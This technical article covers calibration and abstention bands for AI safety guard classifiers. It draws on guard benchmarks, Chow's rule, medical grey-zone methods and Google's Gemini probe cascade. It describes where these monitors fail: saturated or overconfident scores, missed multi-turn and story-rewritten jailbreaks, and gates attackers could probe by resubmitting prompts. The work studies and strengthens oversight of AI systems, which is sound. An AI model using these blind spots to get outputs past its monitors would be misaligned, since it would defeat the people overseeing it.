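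The study's best-known figures are for prompts that attackers had disguised to get past a model's rules. On these, WildGuard had an F1 score (which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct) of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. The authors take this as a warning that an accurate guard can have unreliable confidence, but the figures do not show that WildGuard made many confident errors. With an F1 of 92.8%, at most 13.4% of the verdicts can be wrong, and overconfidence can add no more than that to the ECE because confidence cannot exceed 100%. Unless the two figures rest on different outputs, more than 21 of the 34.9 points must therefore come from bins in which WildGuard was right more often than its confidence suggested. In a gate, such underconfidence sends correct verdicts to the fallback, which takes more time but lets no extra errors through.

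Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the reply. A guard built on the Mistral model had an ECE of 3.0% on 62 replies from Qwen and 30.1% on 45 replies from Solar. With samples this small, some of the difference may be chance, but an operator who replaces the chatbot should still recheck the guard's calibration.

Newer guards are not uniformly better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares thirteen guards on seven datasets, including its own LLaDA-Guard. Its ECE figures are not directly comparable with those from 2024, because the datasets differ. Some of its results:

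| Guard | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.75% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.51% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.91% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.74% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.84% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.77% | 0.63 |

Qwen3Guard ranks unsafe texts above safe ones better than any other guard in the comparison, but it is less well calibrated than the older WildGuard. Llama Guard 4 has a slightly lower ECE than Qwen3Guard but a negative log-likelihood 3.5 times as high, probably because it makes some errors with extreme confidence. Negative log-likelihood has no upper bound and grows quickly when a guard gives the correct label almost no probability. ECE is almost the same whether a guard is wrong with 99% or 99.9999% confidence.

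The overconfident error rate is a more direct measure for a gate. *Safety Reconstructed* defines it as the share of all examples that the guard gets wrong with a confidence above 90%, which is the rate of confident errors in a gate with limits of 0.1 and 0.9. It is 6% in the three-bin example. LLaDA-Guard had a low ECE and a low overconfident error rate, while Qwen3Guard was substantially higher on both.

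LLaDA-Guard gets its score in an unusual way. Instead of predicting a label, it assumes each label in turn, hides some of the text's tokens and measures how well it can reconstruct them. If $x$ is the text to judge and $c$ the rest of the conversation, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \log p(x \mid c, \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid c, \text{safe})$$

where $p$ is an estimate from the reconstructed tokens. The developers' explanation for the better calibration is that the evidence comes from the whole text, so a single suspicious phrase has less influence on the score. They tested this by having the same model predict a label directly, which gave worse ranking and a lower F1, but they report no ECE for that version. The method also takes more computation, because by default the guard scores three random selections of hidden tokens under each label. And its calibration is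 uneven: its ECE ranges from 1.9% on one dataset to 16.0% on another.

ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter model that judges text and images, has the lowest ECE among these newer guards. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, reports an ECE of 4.3%, which scaling with a single temperature reduces to 1.5%. The model's probability comes from a small trained component applied to its internal representation of the conversation, not from a verdict token, so an operator can use this kind of score only with a model built for it.

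### Saturation

A score is saturated when nearly all its values are at or very near 0 or 1. Na compared ResponseGuard with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and found that 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. At that rate, only 20 of 10,000 outputs would have a score in between. Widening the abstention band from 0.2–0.8 to 0.05–0.95 could change the decision only on some of those 20. If the guard were wrong about 1,500 of the 10,000, the band could catch at most 20 of the errors.

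ResponseGuard's scores are spread out, so an abstention band is more useful. Sending the least confident half of the cases to a fallback cut the error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. The two guards differ in their underlying model and training as well as in whether they reason, so the comparison alone does not show that reasoning causes saturation.

Some saturation comes only from rounding. Logit gaps of 6 and 12 both give a score of 1.00 to two decimal places. An operator who has kept the logits or log-probabilities can separate the two scores, since a temperature of 6 turns them into 0.73 and 0.88, but an operator who has kept only the rounded scores cannot. Even with the logits, stretching the scores helps only if wrong verdicts tend to have smaller gaps than right ones. If the errors are spread evenly among the most extreme scores, a wider band takes in right and wrong verdicts alike.

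### How reasoning pushes scores to the extremes

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared the same models' verdicts with and without reasoning first. The models judged whether a prompt or response was safe and whether an answer was faithful to a supporting document. They included ordinary chat models, models built to reason, and models with extra training for one of the tasks. In both modes, the researchers supplied the opening of the verdict and read the probabilities of the two possible labels at the next position.

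Reasoning generally made the verdicts more accurate, by up to 11.1% in the models with extra training. The researchers also raised the threshold for "unsafe" until the model flagged at most 1% of safe texts, and measured the share of unsafe texts it still caught (its recall). For a Llama-3-8B model trained as a safety guard, recall fell from 40.0% without reasoning to 13.8% with it.

With reasoning and an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the same guard caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. Many of those false positives had scores near 1, so a threshold high enough to exclude nearly all of them also excludes most of the unsafe texts. Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, which scaling does not change.

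The gap was smaller, between 2 and 18 percentage points, in the five chat models that had no extra training. Before the safety training, Llama-3-8B's recall was 31.8% without reasoning and 29.5% with it, so most of the difference between 40.0% and 13.8% appeared with that training.

To see how the model's confidence developed, Chegini and colleagues cut its reasoning off after each token and asked for a verdict. In one example, the model gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start and 99% by the end of its reasoning. The average probability across all false positives also rose steadily to near certainty. Part of this rise comes from looking only at false positives, which are by definition safe texts whose scores ended above 0.5. But that selection does not explain why the scores reached almost 1 instead of stopping at 0.6 or 0.7.

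Reasoning did remove many errors. Of the 1,095 safe texts that Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged without reasoning, it cleared 705 when it reasoned, though it also wrongly flagged 63 others. But more of the errors it still made had extreme scores, which fall outside an abstention band.

Averaging over several chains of reasoning should in principle restore intermediate scores, but it may not restore many. Na sampled the reasoning of GuardReasoner-VL-3B five times per input, which changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. For most inputs, the average of five runs would still be close to 0 or 1.

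Chegini and colleagues had more success averaging a model's scores with and without reasoning. Including the score without reasoning makes it possible to rank texts that score alike after reasoning. Suppose two texts both score 0.99 with reasoning, but 0.55 and 0.90 without it. Their averages are 0.77 and 0.95, so a gate with an upper limit of 0.8 abstains on the first and blocks the second, instead of blocking both.

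In their tests with the reasoning model QwQ-32B on unfaithful answers, this average matched or beat the better of the two modes. On questions about Covid-19, where reasoning helped, recall at 1% false positives was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% for the average. The results for safety were less clear. For two of the five chat models, the average had lower recall than the mode without reasoning, for example 33.0% against 36.1% for Qwen2.5-32B. Averaging also requires running the guard twice on every output, once with full reasoning.

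Two simpler alternatives did not eliminate the gap. Having QwQ-32B state its confidence as a number gave an average recall on the safety task of 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, compared with 30.6% and 16.8% for token probabilities. Telling a model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least, say, 90% certain raised recall with reasoning by 18.6 percentage points on one dataset, but answering without reasoning was still better overall.

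### When the interface returns only a label

Everything so far requires the label probabilities, which many closed models do not return. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, show how to fit a temperature without them. Their method uses a setting called logit bias, which some interfaces offer and which adds a chosen number to the logit of a chosen token. Normally the model returns "unsafe" if its hidden score is at least 0.5. If the developer adds

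$$b = -\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

to the logit of "unsafe", the model returns "unsafe" only if the hidden score is at least $t$. For $t = 0.8$, the bias is −1.39. The returned label is then a single bit of information about the score.

By asking repeatedly with different thresholds, one could narrow down each score, but that takes several calls per example. Plaud and colleagues make one call per labelled example, each with a random threshold. Let $\alpha = 1/T$, let $y$ be 1 if the example is really unsafe and 0 if not, and let $B$ be 1 if the model returns "unsafe" and 0 if not. The estimated loss for that example is

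$$\hat{\ell} = \log 2 + \frac{\alpha\,(t_\alpha - y)}{h(t)\,t\,(1-t)}\,(B - B_0)$$

Here $t_\alpha$ is the threshold after temperature scaling, $h(t)$ is the probability density from which the threshold was drawn, and $B_0$ is the bit that a score of exactly 0.5 would have given. The $\log 2$ is the loss for a score of 0.5, and the second term corrects it whenever the actual bit differs from $B_0$. A single estimate is very noisy, but its average over all possible thresholds equals the ordinary negative log-likelihood. The operator can therefore look for the temperature that minimises the average estimate over many examples. The researchers draw more thresholds from near 0 and 1 because extreme thresholds are the most informative when a model makes confident errors.

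They tested the method on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, hiding the probabilities to imitate a closed interface. With 1,024 questions for fitting and one call per question, it achieved over 98% of the improvement from ordinary temperature scaling. Narrowing down each score instead took five or six calls per question to match that. The questions tested reading comprehension and general knowledge, so we don't yet know how well the method works for safety verdicts.

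Measuring the calibration error itself takes much more data when each example provides only one bit instead of a visible probability. Reducing the estimate's squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as many examples with visible probabilities and about 316 times as many with one bit each, according to error bounds that the researchers' simulations closely followed.

The same setting would let an operator run an abstention band on hidden scores with two calls per output, though Plaud and colleagues do not try this. With limits of 0.2 and 0.8, the gate blocks the output if the guard still returns "unsafe" with a bias of −1.39, and passes it if the guard still returns "safe" with a bias of +1.39. Otherwise it abstains. For a guard with a fitted temperature of 3, the biases would be −4.16 and +4.16. This works only if the guard always picks the more probable token and answers with one of the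 two labels. An interface without logit bias shows only which side of 0.5 the score is on, which is not enough for a band.

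## What an abstention band is and how its limits are set

The examples so far have used 0.2 and 0.8 as the limits of the abstention band without justification. If the risk scores are calibrated, an operator can calculate both limits from the losses assigned to the gate's mistakes and to abstaining.

The calculation goes back to early machines for reading printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to misread characters, rejected characters and correct readings. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best rule for choosing which cases to reject, which later authors call Chow's rule.

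### How a band differs from related tools

An abstention band can reduce both kinds of error at once because the gate sends doubtful cases to the fallback, whereas moving a single threshold reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty in one output's score, whereas an abstention band is the same range for every output. Suppose a guard that reasons before its verdict gives an output scores between 0.3 and 0.9 over five runs. A confidence interval for the average score shows how precisely the operator knows that average, and more runs make it narrower. A guard without reasoning may give another output 0.50 every time, and that score will stay in the band however many times the guard is run. Landsheer (2018) makes the same distinction for medicine in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*. A laboratory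 can measure a blood value very precisely and still not know whether the patient has the disease.

A band also does not detect unfamiliar inputs. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot determine the right answer from the information it has. Inputs that look the same may have different labels, or the model may be too simple for the pattern. More training data fixes neither problem. In novelty rejection, the input is too different from the training data. The training set may have had a gap, someone may have built the input to mislead the model, or the kind of inputs people send may have changed.

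A band on a guard's score performs ambiguity rejection. It catches an output if the guard splits its probability between the labels, but the guard may not do so for an unfamiliar output. For example, a request in a dialect that the guard has hardly seen may score 0.01 or 0.99. A novelty detector compares the input with the training data, so it can run as a filter before the guard. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, such a filter works with any model but cannot use the information in the model's output about its mistakes. A rule based on the model's output can use this information, but it is only as good as its confidence measure.

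### Deriving the limits from costs

Let $F$ be the cost of passing a risky output, $B$ the cost of blocking a safe one and $R$ the cost of abstaining, all in the same unit. Correct decisions cost nothing. If $r$ is the probability that an output is risky, the expected costs are

$$\text{pass: } rF \qquad \text{block: } (1-r)B \qquad \text{abstain: } R$$

Passing is cheaper than abstaining if $rF < R$, and blocking is cheaper than abstaining if $(1-r)B < R$. Solving each for $r$ gives

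$$\text{lower limit} = \frac{R}{F} \qquad \text{upper limit} = 1 - \frac{R}{B}$$

Suppose the loss is 100 for passing a risky output, 10 for blocking a safe one and 2 for abstaining. The lower limit is then 2/100 = 0.02, and the upper limit is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80. The table shows the expected losses for four outputs.

| Probability of risk | Pass | Block | Abstain | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | pass |
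| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | abstain |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 2 | abstain |
| 0.90 | 90 | 1 | 2 | block |

An output with a 5% risk is probably fine, but passing it has an expected cost of 5 because the rare mistake has such a high cost. Only the ratios between the costs matter, so multiplying all three by ten leaves the limits unchanged. These ratios can also be worked out from the limits. With limits of 0.2 and 0.8, the operator in the wasp-nest example treats a dangerous reply and a needless refusal as equally bad, and each as five times as bad as an abstention, though few operators would choose those costs if asked.

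If abstaining costs too much, no band exists. Without a band, the gate should switch from passing to blocking where the two cost the same, at $r = B/(F+B)$. In the example this is 10/110, or 0.091, and either decision costs 9.09 there. At every other probability, the cheaper of the two decisions costs less than that. Abstaining is therefore worthwhile for some outputs only if

$$R < \frac{FB}{F+B}$$

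Bao-Gang Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the same condition. As $R$ rises towards 9.09, the two limits close in on 0.091, not on 0.5:

| Cost of abstaining | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 9.09 or more | no band | no band |

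If a growing queue makes each review more expensive, the gate should mostly respond by blocking more outputs, because the upper limit moves much further than the lower one.

### Why the calculation needs calibrated scores

The derivation uses $r$, the actual probability of risk, but the gate has only a score. The usual practice is to substitute the score for $r$, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* calls the plug-in rule. This raises the expected loss when the guard is overconfident. For a guard with a fitted temperature of 3, a raw score of 0.02 corresponds to a real risk of about 21%. A gate with its lower limit at a raw 0.02 would pass such an output at an expected loss of 21, compared with 2 for abstaining. To get the intended limits of 0.02 and 0.80, the operator would have to set the raw limits to 0.0000085 and 0.985.

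However, the rule needs good probability estimates only near the two limits, as Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues point out in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (2008). If the gate abstains at both 0.4 and 0.6, giving an output a score of 0.4 when it should be 0.6 makes no difference. A guard's expected calibration error therefore doesn't show whether it suits a particular band, since the error can be high when the scores near the limits are accurate and low when they are wrong. A lower limit of 0.02 is hard to check because unsafe outputs are scarce at that score. Among 100 outputs with a real risk of 2%, there is a 13% chance that none are unsafe.

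If the scores are calibrated, the operator can also estimate the number of errors without any labels. The expected number of mistakes is the sum of $r$ over the outputs the gate passes, plus the sum of $1-r$ over those it blocks. If the gate passes 1,000 outputs with an average score of 0.01, about 10 of them should be unsafe. Chow's 1970 paper gives a general version of this result, which derives the error rate from how often the system rejects at each setting. The estimate depends on the scores being calibrated, so it can't be used to check calibration. If the real risk of those 1,000 outputs averages 5%, about 50 of them are unsafe, but the gate's scores still add up to 10.

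### Starting from a review budget

Many operators know how many cases their reviewers can handle but not what a review costs. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) start from that capacity and look for the pair of limits that uses it best. They assume perfectly calibrated scores and a reviewer who never makes a mistake.

If every mistake is equally bad, reviewing an output with risk score $r$ prevents $\min(r, 1-r)$ mistakes on average. This is largest at $r = 0.5$ and falls equally on both sides, so the best band is symmetric around 0.5, whatever the distribution of the scores. Under other objectives, such as F1, the most useful reviews are no longer centred on 0.5. The threshold that maximises F1 is half of the F1 score it achieves, so a guard with a best F1 of 0.8 has its threshold at 0.4.

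Unequal costs have a similar effect. A review then saves $\min(rF, (1-r)B)$, which is largest at $r = 0.091$ in the example. An operator with a limited number of reviews should use them on the outputs where this saving is highest. If the budget runs out once the saving has fallen to 5, the band is 0.05 to 0.50, the same band as if each abstention had cost 5. An operator can therefore work out the cost per abstention that a budget implies and check whether it is sensible.

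Muric and Minton's main formula counts only the unsafe cases (which they call positives) that the system finds, either automatically or through the reviewer. Moving the upper limit only shifts cases between these two groups, so it cannot change the count. They observe that the upper limit has little effect in their simulations and attribute this to the distribution of the scores, but it follows from the formula. Taken literally, the formula would give the top score to a gate that blocks everything, but they mention that one can count all correct decisions instead. The argument for the symmetric band relies on that version.

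Their simulations also show that later reviews prevent fewer errors than earlier ones. Calibrated scores should produce this pattern, because widening the band adds outputs that the guard is increasingly likely to classify correctly. If the guard is saturated, even the first reviews may prevent few errors.

### Three methods from medical testing

Medicine has the same problem, with better records. For example, a raised level of prostate-specific antigen can indicate prostate cancer but also has harmless causes, and *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) uses this test to motivate abstention. Landsheer compares three methods for finding a middle range of test results on which doctors should not base a diagnosis. The methods use sensitivity, also called recall, and specificity, the share of healthy people the test correctly clears (one minus the false positive rate).

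The two-graph method, TG-ROC, starts from a chosen value for both sensitivity and specificity, often 95%. At 95%, the lower limit is the result below which only 5% of people with the disease fall, and the upper limit is the result above which only 5% of healthy people fall. Results in between are inconclusive. If a test is very good, the lower limit can end up above the upper one. *Interval of Uncertainty* (Landsheer, 2016) reports that the method's developers suggest using a single threshold in that case. The band also disappears in Chow's rule when the penalty for abstaining is too high, but here it disappears because the test hardly needs it.

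The grey zone method sets its limits from how common the disease is and how sure the doctor wants to be. In one example, 10% of children have an iron deficiency, so the odds are 1 to 9. Missing a sick child is serious, so the doctor wants the probability of deficiency to be at most 0.1% after a negative result. Treating a healthy child does little harm, so a probability of 70% is enough after a positive one. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, which are 21 times as high as 1 to 9. A positive result therefore has to multiply the odds by at least 21, and a negative result has to multiply them by at most 0.009. The method converts these factors into a required sensitivity and specificity, which determine the limits. On data from 210 children, it left 88% without a diagnosis.

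These targets resemble the limits in Chow's rule, but the 0.1% is an average over all the children below the lower limit. Chow's lower limit is the risk of a case exactly at the limit, which is higher than that average.

The uncertain interval method finds the test results that distinguish worst between sick and healthy people. It plots each group's results as a curve and finds where the two curves cross. The doctor then chooses a low limit for sensitivity and specificity, 55% by default, and the method finds the range of results around the crossing within which the test does not exceed that limit.

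A test result at the crossing is equally likely in both groups, so it leaves the probability of disease where it was before the test. Landsheer describes a decision near the crossing as no better than a coin toss, which is true only if the two groups are equally common. If 1% of a chatbot's outputs are unsafe, an output at the crossing has a 1% risk of being unsafe, and with the costs above, the gate should pass it.

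### What the methods did with real patients

Landsheer applied all three methods to a blood test for carriers of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease, using data from 75 carriers and 134 women who were not carriers. The targets were 95% sensitivity and specificity for TG-ROC, post-test probabilities of 95% and 5% for the grey zone, and 60% sensitivity and specificity inside the uncertain interval.

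| Method | Share set aside | Accuracy among the rest | Correct diagnoses as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0% | 83% | 83% |
| Uncertain interval | 20% | 85% | 68% |
| Grey zone | 42% | 89% | 51% |
| TG-ROC | 53% | 89% | 42% |

TG-ROC set aside more than half of the women, and its sensitivity and specificity among the others were still below 95%. The limits were set to keep wrong decisions to 5% of all the women in each group, but these two figures count only the women who received a decision. Out of every 100 women who were not carriers, 30 had results below the lower limit, 65 fell between the limits and 5 were above the upper limit. Only 35 of them received a decision, so the specificity was 30 out of 35, or 86%. Out of every 100 carriers, 5 were below the lower limit, 31 between the limits and 64 above the upper limit, so the sensitivity was 64 out of 69,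 or 93%.

A middle range mostly removes people whom a single threshold would have diagnosed correctly, because correct diagnoses are more common. The errors in the outer ranges remain and make up a larger share of the smaller group that is left. The figures for the carriers refute the claim by TG-ROC's developers, quoted in Landsheer's 2016 paper, that the method guarantees at least 95% for results outside the middle range. The grey zone also missed its targets, with probabilities of 90% and 7% after the test instead of 95% and 5%. The mix of people changed too, since carriers were 36% of the whole group but 52% of those who received a decision from TG-ROC.

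A gate's operator can make the same mistake by promising one false positive rate and measuring another. Suppose 900 outputs are safe, and the operator sets the upper limit so that the gate blocks only 5% of them, which is 45. If another 450 safe outputs fall in the band, the gate decides the remaining 450 and wrongly blocks 45 of those. Its false positive rate is 5% among all safe outputs but 10% among the safe outputs it decides.

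A wider middle range is not always wasteful. Ozturk, Esenboga and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement of Uncertainty in Prediction of No-Reflow Phenomenon*, used a blood index to predict which of 510 heart attack patients would still have poor blood flow after cardiologists had reopened the artery. The grey zone held 220 patients and the uncertain interval only 40. Accuracy was 82.4% outside the grey zone and 80.4% outside the uncertain interval, a difference that could be due to chance. Judged by accuracy alone, setting aside the extra 180 patients brought almost no benefit.

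However, the counts behind those percentages show that the test made fewer mistakes with the grey zone. It missed 9 patients with poor blood flow and raised 42 false alarms, compared with 27 misses and 65 false alarms with the uncertain interval. Under the penalties used earlier (100 for a miss, 10 for a false alarm and 2 for an abstention), the grey zone totals 1,760 and the uncertain interval 3,430. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the grey zone would have the lower total only if the penalty for an abstention were less than about 23% of the penalty for a mistake. The choice between these medical methods therefore depends on the penalties, even though the methods don't specify any.

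### The cascade for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind detects prompts in which users ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. A probe, which is a small classifier that takes little compute, reads the model's internal activations as the model processes a prompt and produces a single score. If the score falls between two limits, the system sends the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a detector that takes more compute, and uses its classification instead. The probe doesn't use token probabilities, but the same reasoning applies to its score.

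A simple way to set the limits is to start from the best single threshold and extend the band equally far in both directions. Another is to search freely for the best pair of limits. The free search can also choose a symmetric band, so it can never do worse than the simple method on the data used to choose the limits.

Under the cost formula, the best band can be far from symmetric around the single threshold. With costs of 100, 10 and 2, the threshold is 0.091 and the band's limits are 0.02 and 0.80. In logits, the scale the Gemini probe uses, the lower limit is 1.6 below the threshold and the upper limit is 3.7 above it.

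The free search starts by sending every labelled prompt to Flash. It then works inwards from both ends of the score range, letting the probe pass the lowest-scoring prompts and flag the highest-scoring ones. For each end, it tracks how many calls to Flash this saves and how many errors it adds. The two ends don't affect each other, so the search can always extend whichever end currently adds the least error per saved call. Some points along the way require choosing at random between two pairs of limits, but the point with the lowest error never does. Kramár and colleagues consider this convenient for security, because an attacker could exploit a random gate by sending the same prompt until it got through.

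This procedure requires labelled prompts that resemble the ones the system will receive. It doesn't require calibrated scores or a set penalty for the fallback's mistakes, because it counts those mistakes directly.

The cascade had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The error is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks. At the best setting, the cascade sent only a small share of prompts to Flash (the paper gives 8% in some places and 3% in others). Widening the band further raised the error. The result is encouraging but not firm, because the error bars are wide and the researchers chose the best setting using the test data.

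### BanglaVeilGuard's refuse, review and allow rule

Hassan and Hossain publish the complete rule for BanglaVeilGuard, the gate for Bangla prompts in which no reviewer handled the prompts marked "review". Its classifier divides probability among three labels: unsafe, safe, and safe-sensitive, which covers harmless requests on delicate subjects. The gate refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it allows the prompt if any label has a probability above 0.55 and sends it to review if none does. The developers chose these thresholds using 348 labelled prompts, and they keep a stricter refusal threshold of 0.35 for deployments that need to catch more unsafe prompts.

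The review outcome is not a band of risk scores, as three invented prompts show.

| Unsafe | Safe | Safe-sensitive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.00 | refuse |
| 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.02 | allow |
| 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 | review |

The gate allows the second prompt, which has a 42% chance of being unsafe, but reviews the third, which has no chance of being unsafe and is in doubt only between two harmless labels. A rule based only on the probability of "unsafe", with limits of 0.2 and 0.43, would review the second prompt and allow the third. If the classifier gives "safe-sensitive" no probability, the gate never reviews anything, because every prompt uncertain enough for review has already reached the refusal threshold.

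The paper reports testing the guard on 354 prompts, but its percentages for the guard fit a total of 186 (96 unsafe and 90 harmless). If the total was 186, the gate refused 103 prompts outright, 18 of them harmless, and sent another 25 to review, 20 of them harmless.

### Whether the fallback decides better

The argument for a band has three premises. The first is that the gate's errors fall inside the band more often than its correct decisions do. The second is that future inputs resemble the calibration sample, the labelled examples the operator used to choose the limits. The third is that the fallback decides the cases in the band better than the gate would have.

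Confident errors can undermine the first premise, especially on rare inputs. *Learning to reject meets longtail learning* reports an image-classification test in which Chow's rule worked much better for common classes than for rare ones. Unfamiliar inputs can undermine the second premise. The premise about the fallback gets less attention, perhaps because it seems obvious when the fallback is a person.

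Grandvalet and colleagues provide a way to test it, since their version of Chow's rule allows abstention to cost more for risky cases than for safe ones. Suppose handling a case costs $c$, and the fallback passes a share $m$ of the risky outputs in the band and blocks a share $w$ of the safe ones. Abstaining then costs $R_1 = c + mF$ on a risky output and $R_0 = c + wB$ on a safe one. The limits become

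$$\text{lower} = \frac{R_0}{F - R_1 + R_0} \qquad \text{upper} = \frac{B - R_0}{B - R_0 + R_1}$$

With $F = 100$, $B = 10$ and $c = 2$, a perfect reviewer gives limits of 0.02 and 0.80. If the reviewer instead misses 10% of the risky outputs and wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones, the expected loss from abstaining is 12 on a risky output and 2.5 on a safe one, and the limits become 0.028 and 0.38. At a risk of 0.5, the gate should now block instead of abstaining, because the reviewer would let through too many risky outputs.

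A band exists only if

$$m + w + c\,\frac{F+B}{FB} < 1$$

In the example, the last term on the left is 0.22, so the reviewer's two error rates must add up to less than 0.78. A reviewer who misses half of the risky outputs and wrongly blocks 30% of the safe ones is better than chance, but not worth asking, because the rates add up to 0.80. Both rates must be measured on cases inside the band. These are often harder than average, so a reviewer's overall accuracy may overstate their accuracy inside the band. For example, the people who labelled the training data for Granite Guardian agreed much less about replies to jailbreak attempts than about unethical prompts.

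Nobody can recover these assumptions from the limits alone. Limits of 0.028 and 0.38 would also follow from a perfect reviewer and costs of 2 for abstaining, 72 for passing a risky output and 3.25 for blocking a safe one. Bao-Gang Hu shows that, in general, a rule with abstention has more cost terms than can be determined from its decisions.

In the Gemini cascade, the fallback model, Flash, had a lower weighted error overall than the probe used as the gate (2.04% against 2.64%), but not on every kind of prompt.

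| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Missed attacks inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks with known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |

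These rates cover all prompts of each kind, including those outside the band. The cascade's own error is better evidence for the fallback. It fell as the band widened to its best setting, because sending more prompts to Flash prevented more weighted error than it caused. Beyond that setting, Flash overrode the probe on prompts where the probe was more often right. A fallback that is stronger on average can therefore still make the system worse if the band is too wide.

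BanglaVeilGuard's fallback, a fixed refusal or request for clarification, fails more plainly. It was wrong for 20 of the 25 reviewed prompts, while allowing all 25 would have been wrong for only 5. If passing an unsafe prompt is ten times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the fixed response still does only two-fifths as much harm as allowing every prompt. But it uses no information that the classifier lacked, so the operator could have had the same result by simply refusing those prompts. To do better, the fallback would have to distinguish the 5 unsafe prompts from the 20 harmless ones, for instance by passing all 25 to a person or a stronger model.

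## How to measure a gate that can abstain

Suppose a gate checks 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are risky (unsafe or wrong). It blocks 60 of the risky outputs, passes 10 and abstains on 30. It also blocks 999 safe outputs and abstains on 4,000 other safe ones. Its precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, is 60 out of 1,059, or 5.7%. Its recall depends on how one counts the 30 risky outputs in the abstention band. It is 60% if they count as missed, 90% if they count as caught, and 86% (60 out of 70) if they are left out.

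The ambiguity disappears if the operator publishes a three-by-two table, with a row for each thing the gate can do:

| | Risky (100) | Safe (99,900) | Share of the row that is risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 60 | 999 | 5.7% |
| Abstained | 30 | 4,000 | 0.74% |
| Passed | 10 | 94,901 | 0.01% |

From these six counts, a reader can work out the rates under any convention:

| Treatment of the band | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
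|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as passed | 60% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Left out | 86% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Counts as blocked | 90% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Counts as a mistake every time | 60% | 5.0% | 1.2% |

No single way of counting abstentions gives this gate both a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. A developer who reported that pair would be counting abstentions as blocked when calculating recall and as passed when calculating the false positive rate.

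The fallback also affects what users experience. The reviewer from the previous section misses 10% of the risky outputs in the band and wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones. Together, the gate and the reviewer block 87 risky outputs and 1,199 safe ones, for a recall of 87% and a false positive rate of 1.2%. The operator needs the reviewer's counts as well as the gate's to calculate these rates.

### Unreadable heart scans

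Medical researchers often leave out the middle row. In *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*, Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012) reviewed studies of coronary CT angiography, a heart scan that doctors use to look for narrowed arteries. Some scans are unreadable, for example because of calcium deposits in the vessels. Landsheer reports that 109 of the 120 studies had unreadable results, but only 26 gave enough information to fill in a three-by-two table. In 20 studies, it was unclear how the researchers had converted unreadable results into a result for each patient.

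In *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) reanalysed the 26 usable studies under each convention.

| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity (recall) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Count as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Count as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Count as a mistake every time | 91.7% | 76.2% |

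Schuetz and colleagues recommend the last convention, which they call "intention to diagnose". An unreadable scan counts as a miss if the patient is ill and as a false alarm if not. Ma and colleagues object that this makes the test look worse than it is. In a simulation with 10% of results unreadable, the convention underestimated both sensitivity and specificity by about 12%. They argue that leaving unreadable scans out is fair if, among patients with the same true condition, the chance of an unreadable scan does not depend on what the scan would have shown.

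That defence cannot work for a gate, because the score itself determines which outputs land in the band, whereas a heart scan may be unreadable for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. Leaving out the band removes the cases that were hardest for the guard, so the remaining figures measure performance on an easier task.

### Measures of the ranking

Most published figures for guards measure how well the score ranks outputs, not how a gate with particular limits performs. One is AUROC, the chance that a random risky output scores higher than a random safe one, with a tie counting as half. Another is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as a single threshold is lowered.

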